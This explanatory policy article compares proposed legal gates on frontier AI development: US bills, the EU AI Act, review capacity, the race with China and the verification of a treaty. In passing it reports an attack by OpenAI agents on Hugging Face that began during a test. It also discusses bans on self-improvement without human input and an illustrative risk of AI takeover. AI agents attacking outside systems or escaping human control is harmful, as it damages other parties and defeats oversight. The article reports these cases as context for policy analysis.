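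The sponsors have also described superintelligence in two ways. Their press release describes it as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes it as systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Some current models arguably meet the second description, so the law's wording could determine whether it bans a future technology or products already on sale.

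Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has outlined a bill that comes closer to an approval gate, the Human Control Over AI Act. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes it using a summary Khanna gave to CNBC. The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. The agency would license both training and deployment. Independent auditors inside every frontier developer would report directly to the agency, so a company couldn't choose what the auditors passed on. Employees who disabled safeguards or logging would face criminal penalties.

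Of the six arrangements, this one comes closest to meeting the requirements for a gate, at least as summarized. But Common Dreams describes the target as AI that can improve itself and modify its objectives "without human input". If a manager's signature counts as input, the ban would apply to almost nothing that developers do today. If input means a substantial share of the work, the agency would have to find out how much of the research humans did, perhaps through comprehension audits. Khanna announced his plan on 28 September, and it is unclear whether he has introduced the bill since.

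### Powers that begin after release

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including frontier models. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

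The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, nearly the same threshold as in the Sanders–Casar bill. In Europe, however, a company that reaches the threshold can continue its work. It has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer. It then has to test the model and manage its risks. The Act also largely excludes research and development before a model goes on the market. A company in California could therefore use a new model to build its successor for months before the Commission could restrict it.

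The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan US bill, would require companies to keep the ability to stop or shut down their systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that companies would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown only after such an incident, and a company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

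Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The bill covers a system only if the computing power used to train it cost over $100 million and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new model would therefore be exempt at first, and one used only inside the company would stay exempt. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. It apparently wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face attack, which began during a test and involved an unreleased model.

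Officials sometimes intervene without a law designed for the purpose. The US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model because of a vulnerability. The Institute for Law & AI takes no position on whether this was wise, but objects that the government improvised with legally doubtful powers and gave the company no due process. Even people who dislike regulation might prefer a gate set by law, because a company would know in advance what could stop it and how to appeal.

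Donald Trump signed the White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It gives officials no power to stop anything, and nobody can enforce it in court, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor might expose a company that ignored its own controls, but couldn't block a training run.

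### When the reviewer is late

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release. If it missed a statutory deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

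Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that this is "not really a gate". The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response, and it could face liability for severe harm. Khan thinks this would work for most risks but not for catastrophic ones, because a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer would no longer even have to wait, so the rule would constrain developers least when CAISI was too busy to finish on time.

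Suppose a stronger law requires a review before any new model helps with AI research. Five developers each finish one model a month, or 60 a year in total, and a review occupies one team for six weeks. An agency with four teams can complete about 35 reviews a year. If missed deadlines count as permission, 25 models a year go through without a completed review. If AI doubles the pace of development, that rises to 85 out of 120. If developers have to wait for a completed review instead, the backlog grows by 25 models a year at the original pace and by 85 at the faster one. Keeping up would take seven teams at first and 14 after the pace doubled.

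Either default can be abused. Automatic permission gives companies a reason to overload the agency with submissions or to answer its questions slowly. If developers have to wait, a government can punish a company it dislikes by doing nothing. An administration could prolong the Sanders–Casar pause, for example, by leaving posts in the new department empty.

Khan suggests a limited extension when the agency misses a deadline. US drug law offers another solution by using both defaults. A company may generally start a clinical trial 30 days after filing its plans unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, but it can't sell the drug until the agency approves it. An AI law could allow small trial runs after a short wait and require explicit approval for large ones. Drug companies also pay fees that help fund the reviewers, and AI developers could easily afford to do the same.

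Time may be a tighter constraint than money. Khan calculates that a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people about 11 weeks, so 60 such reviews a year would need only a little over 30 full-time staff. But each review would still take about 11 weeks, and a developer may have a new model every month. Hiring more people would shorten the queue much more than it shortened each review, because reviewers need time to learn how a company works.

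The agency would also have difficulty finding the right staff. Khan points out that the necessary expertise barely exists outside frontier developers, which pay far more than the government. The agency would have to hire their former employees and set rules against conflicts of interest. It would also have to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, and there is no agreed method for doing so. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop one with the companies and use measurements they supply. Outside researchers would need to check those measurements, or the companies could end up deciding what counts as dangerous.

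OpenAI wants federal law to replace state rules on the same risks. Khan also warns Congress against abolishing the state rules before a federal replacement is ready. Congress could abolish them in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop its methods, and in the meantime neither the states nor the federal government would have working rules.

### The case against mandatory gates

Trump's main argument is that companies will be careful anyway. According to Common Dreams, he told reporters on the day of the accord that the executives "don't want anything to go wrong" because their companies are at stake, and that they would be "policing each other". Companies do have a lot to lose from a disaster, as OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face attack suggest, but most of the harm could fall on other people.

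Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, argued that Congress is "obviously less qualified" to understand frontier AI than the people building it. This is true, and a good reason not to write technical standards into a statute. It is a weaker objection to an expert agency, since Congress already leaves the evaluation of medicines and reactors to agencies. But it also applies to an agency that can't hire people who understand the research.

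Mandatory approval could also do harm. It would give officials a way to favour some companies. Khan accepts that it is legitimate to want to keep a single government censor from controlling releases, and she compares compulsory audits and evaluations to a "tollbooth" that a start-up would reach just as it began to compete with the largest developers. Some advocates of AI safety also find the Sanders–Casar bill too blunt. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its sponsors but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

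The administration has so far preferred voluntary review. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that Trump signed an order in June setting up a process for developers to share models with the government before release. The Standard adds that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release. Congress could override that order with a law, but the president could veto it.

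The November elections have improved the bills' prospects only somewhat. Democrats take over the House in January 2027, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, who helped introduce the Sanders–Casar bill, wants a pause on advanced AI to be a priority from the first day. But any bill that hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced, and overriding a veto would take two thirds of both chambers. The kill-switch bill is more modest and has a Republican co-sponsor. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends.

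### Whether a domestic gate hands China the lead

"Whoever wins superintelligence wins," Trump said in September, as quoted by Roll Call. On this view, a gate that binds only American companies could let China win. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Khanna, who shares part of their concern, calls losing the race "an economic and national security nightmare" in EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI* and argues that America can't regulate AI if Chinese models become the default.

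The AI Futures Project estimates that American developers are about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. It thinks China would still need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on American models' outputs and using American algorithms. A halt in the United States alone could therefore last about a year before the lead disappeared.

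An approval gate would normally delay research much less than a halt. Suppose American companies lead Chinese ones by six months, and both would move at the same speed without reviews. A 10-day review after every 90 days of work delays American companies by about 37 days a year, so the lead lasts five years. If AI shortens the work between reviews to nine days, the reviews take up about 192 days a year and the lead is gone in 11 months. The objection that a gate would let China catch up is therefore weak today but could become strong once AI does most of the research. The calculation probably overstates the loss, because slower American progress would also leave Chinese companies with less to copy.

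The AI Futures Project gives several reasons to accept some loss. China might adopt similar rules because it also wants AI to be safe, and American officials would gain experience that could help with a later treaty. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government, so racing ahead might give China the same capabilities soon afterwards. If companies used the extra time to improve security, the United States might have a larger lead once AI surpassed people.

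The group adds that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. This makes a domestic gate less risky, but it also means the government might drop the reviews just as models became most dangerous. The group is highly uncertain about the real risks. In its illustrative example, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk of an irreversible takeover, and careful domestic regulation that keeps the country ahead of China reduces this to around 40%. The group would prefer an international agreement because the remaining risk is still unacceptably high.

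### What a treaty would have to verify

Sanders compares the task to the nuclear treaties that Ronald Reagan negotiated with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The comparison is encouraging because the two governments agreed to inspections even though they distrusted each other. But an AI treaty would be harder to verify than one covering missiles, which inspectors could count. Inspectors would need to know where the chips are and what they are being used for, and the same chips can switch from serving customers to training a model within a day.

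Auditors inside companies might be enough for domestic rules, but the AI Futures Project would also want physical checks for agreements between countries. These could include devices that monitor the data passing between chips, or changes to data centres that let them run models but not train them. Neither is ready for use on that scale. If governments had to act without them, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips to convince the other that it was complying.

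Inspectors would also have to find chips that a country hadn't declared. About 630 H100 chips running at half their full speed could perform 10^25 operations in a year. They would fit into roughly 80 servers, which a government could hide fairly easily. A run of 10^27 operations in the same time would take about 63,000 chips and a large power supply. So a treaty that aimed to stop only the largest runs would be far easier to verify, at least until better algorithms made smaller runs dangerous.

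A treaty that required human approval of each step would be even harder to verify. American and Chinese inspectors could check that an official in the other country had signed a form before a training run, but they could not easily check whether the official understood the run or was free to refuse it. Each country could let the other's experts take part in its reviews, but those experts would see research that the host government wants to keep secret. A treaty might therefore have to rely mainly on limits that inspectors can measure and leave approvals to each country.

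The AI Futures Project thinks a treaty could gain years or even decades, compared with about one year for domestic rules. But more unused chips could also build up in that time, so the group's proposed treaty includes "mutually assured compute destruction".

So far, the United States and China have agreed only to talk. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, Axios reported. In December, Khanna repeated his principles for a treaty, which include a global pause on recursive self-improvement, mandatory audits and "robust verification". He conceded that a comprehensive treaty "will not happen tomorrow" with Trump in office, and proposed starting with narrower problems, such as AI-driven attacks on the internet.
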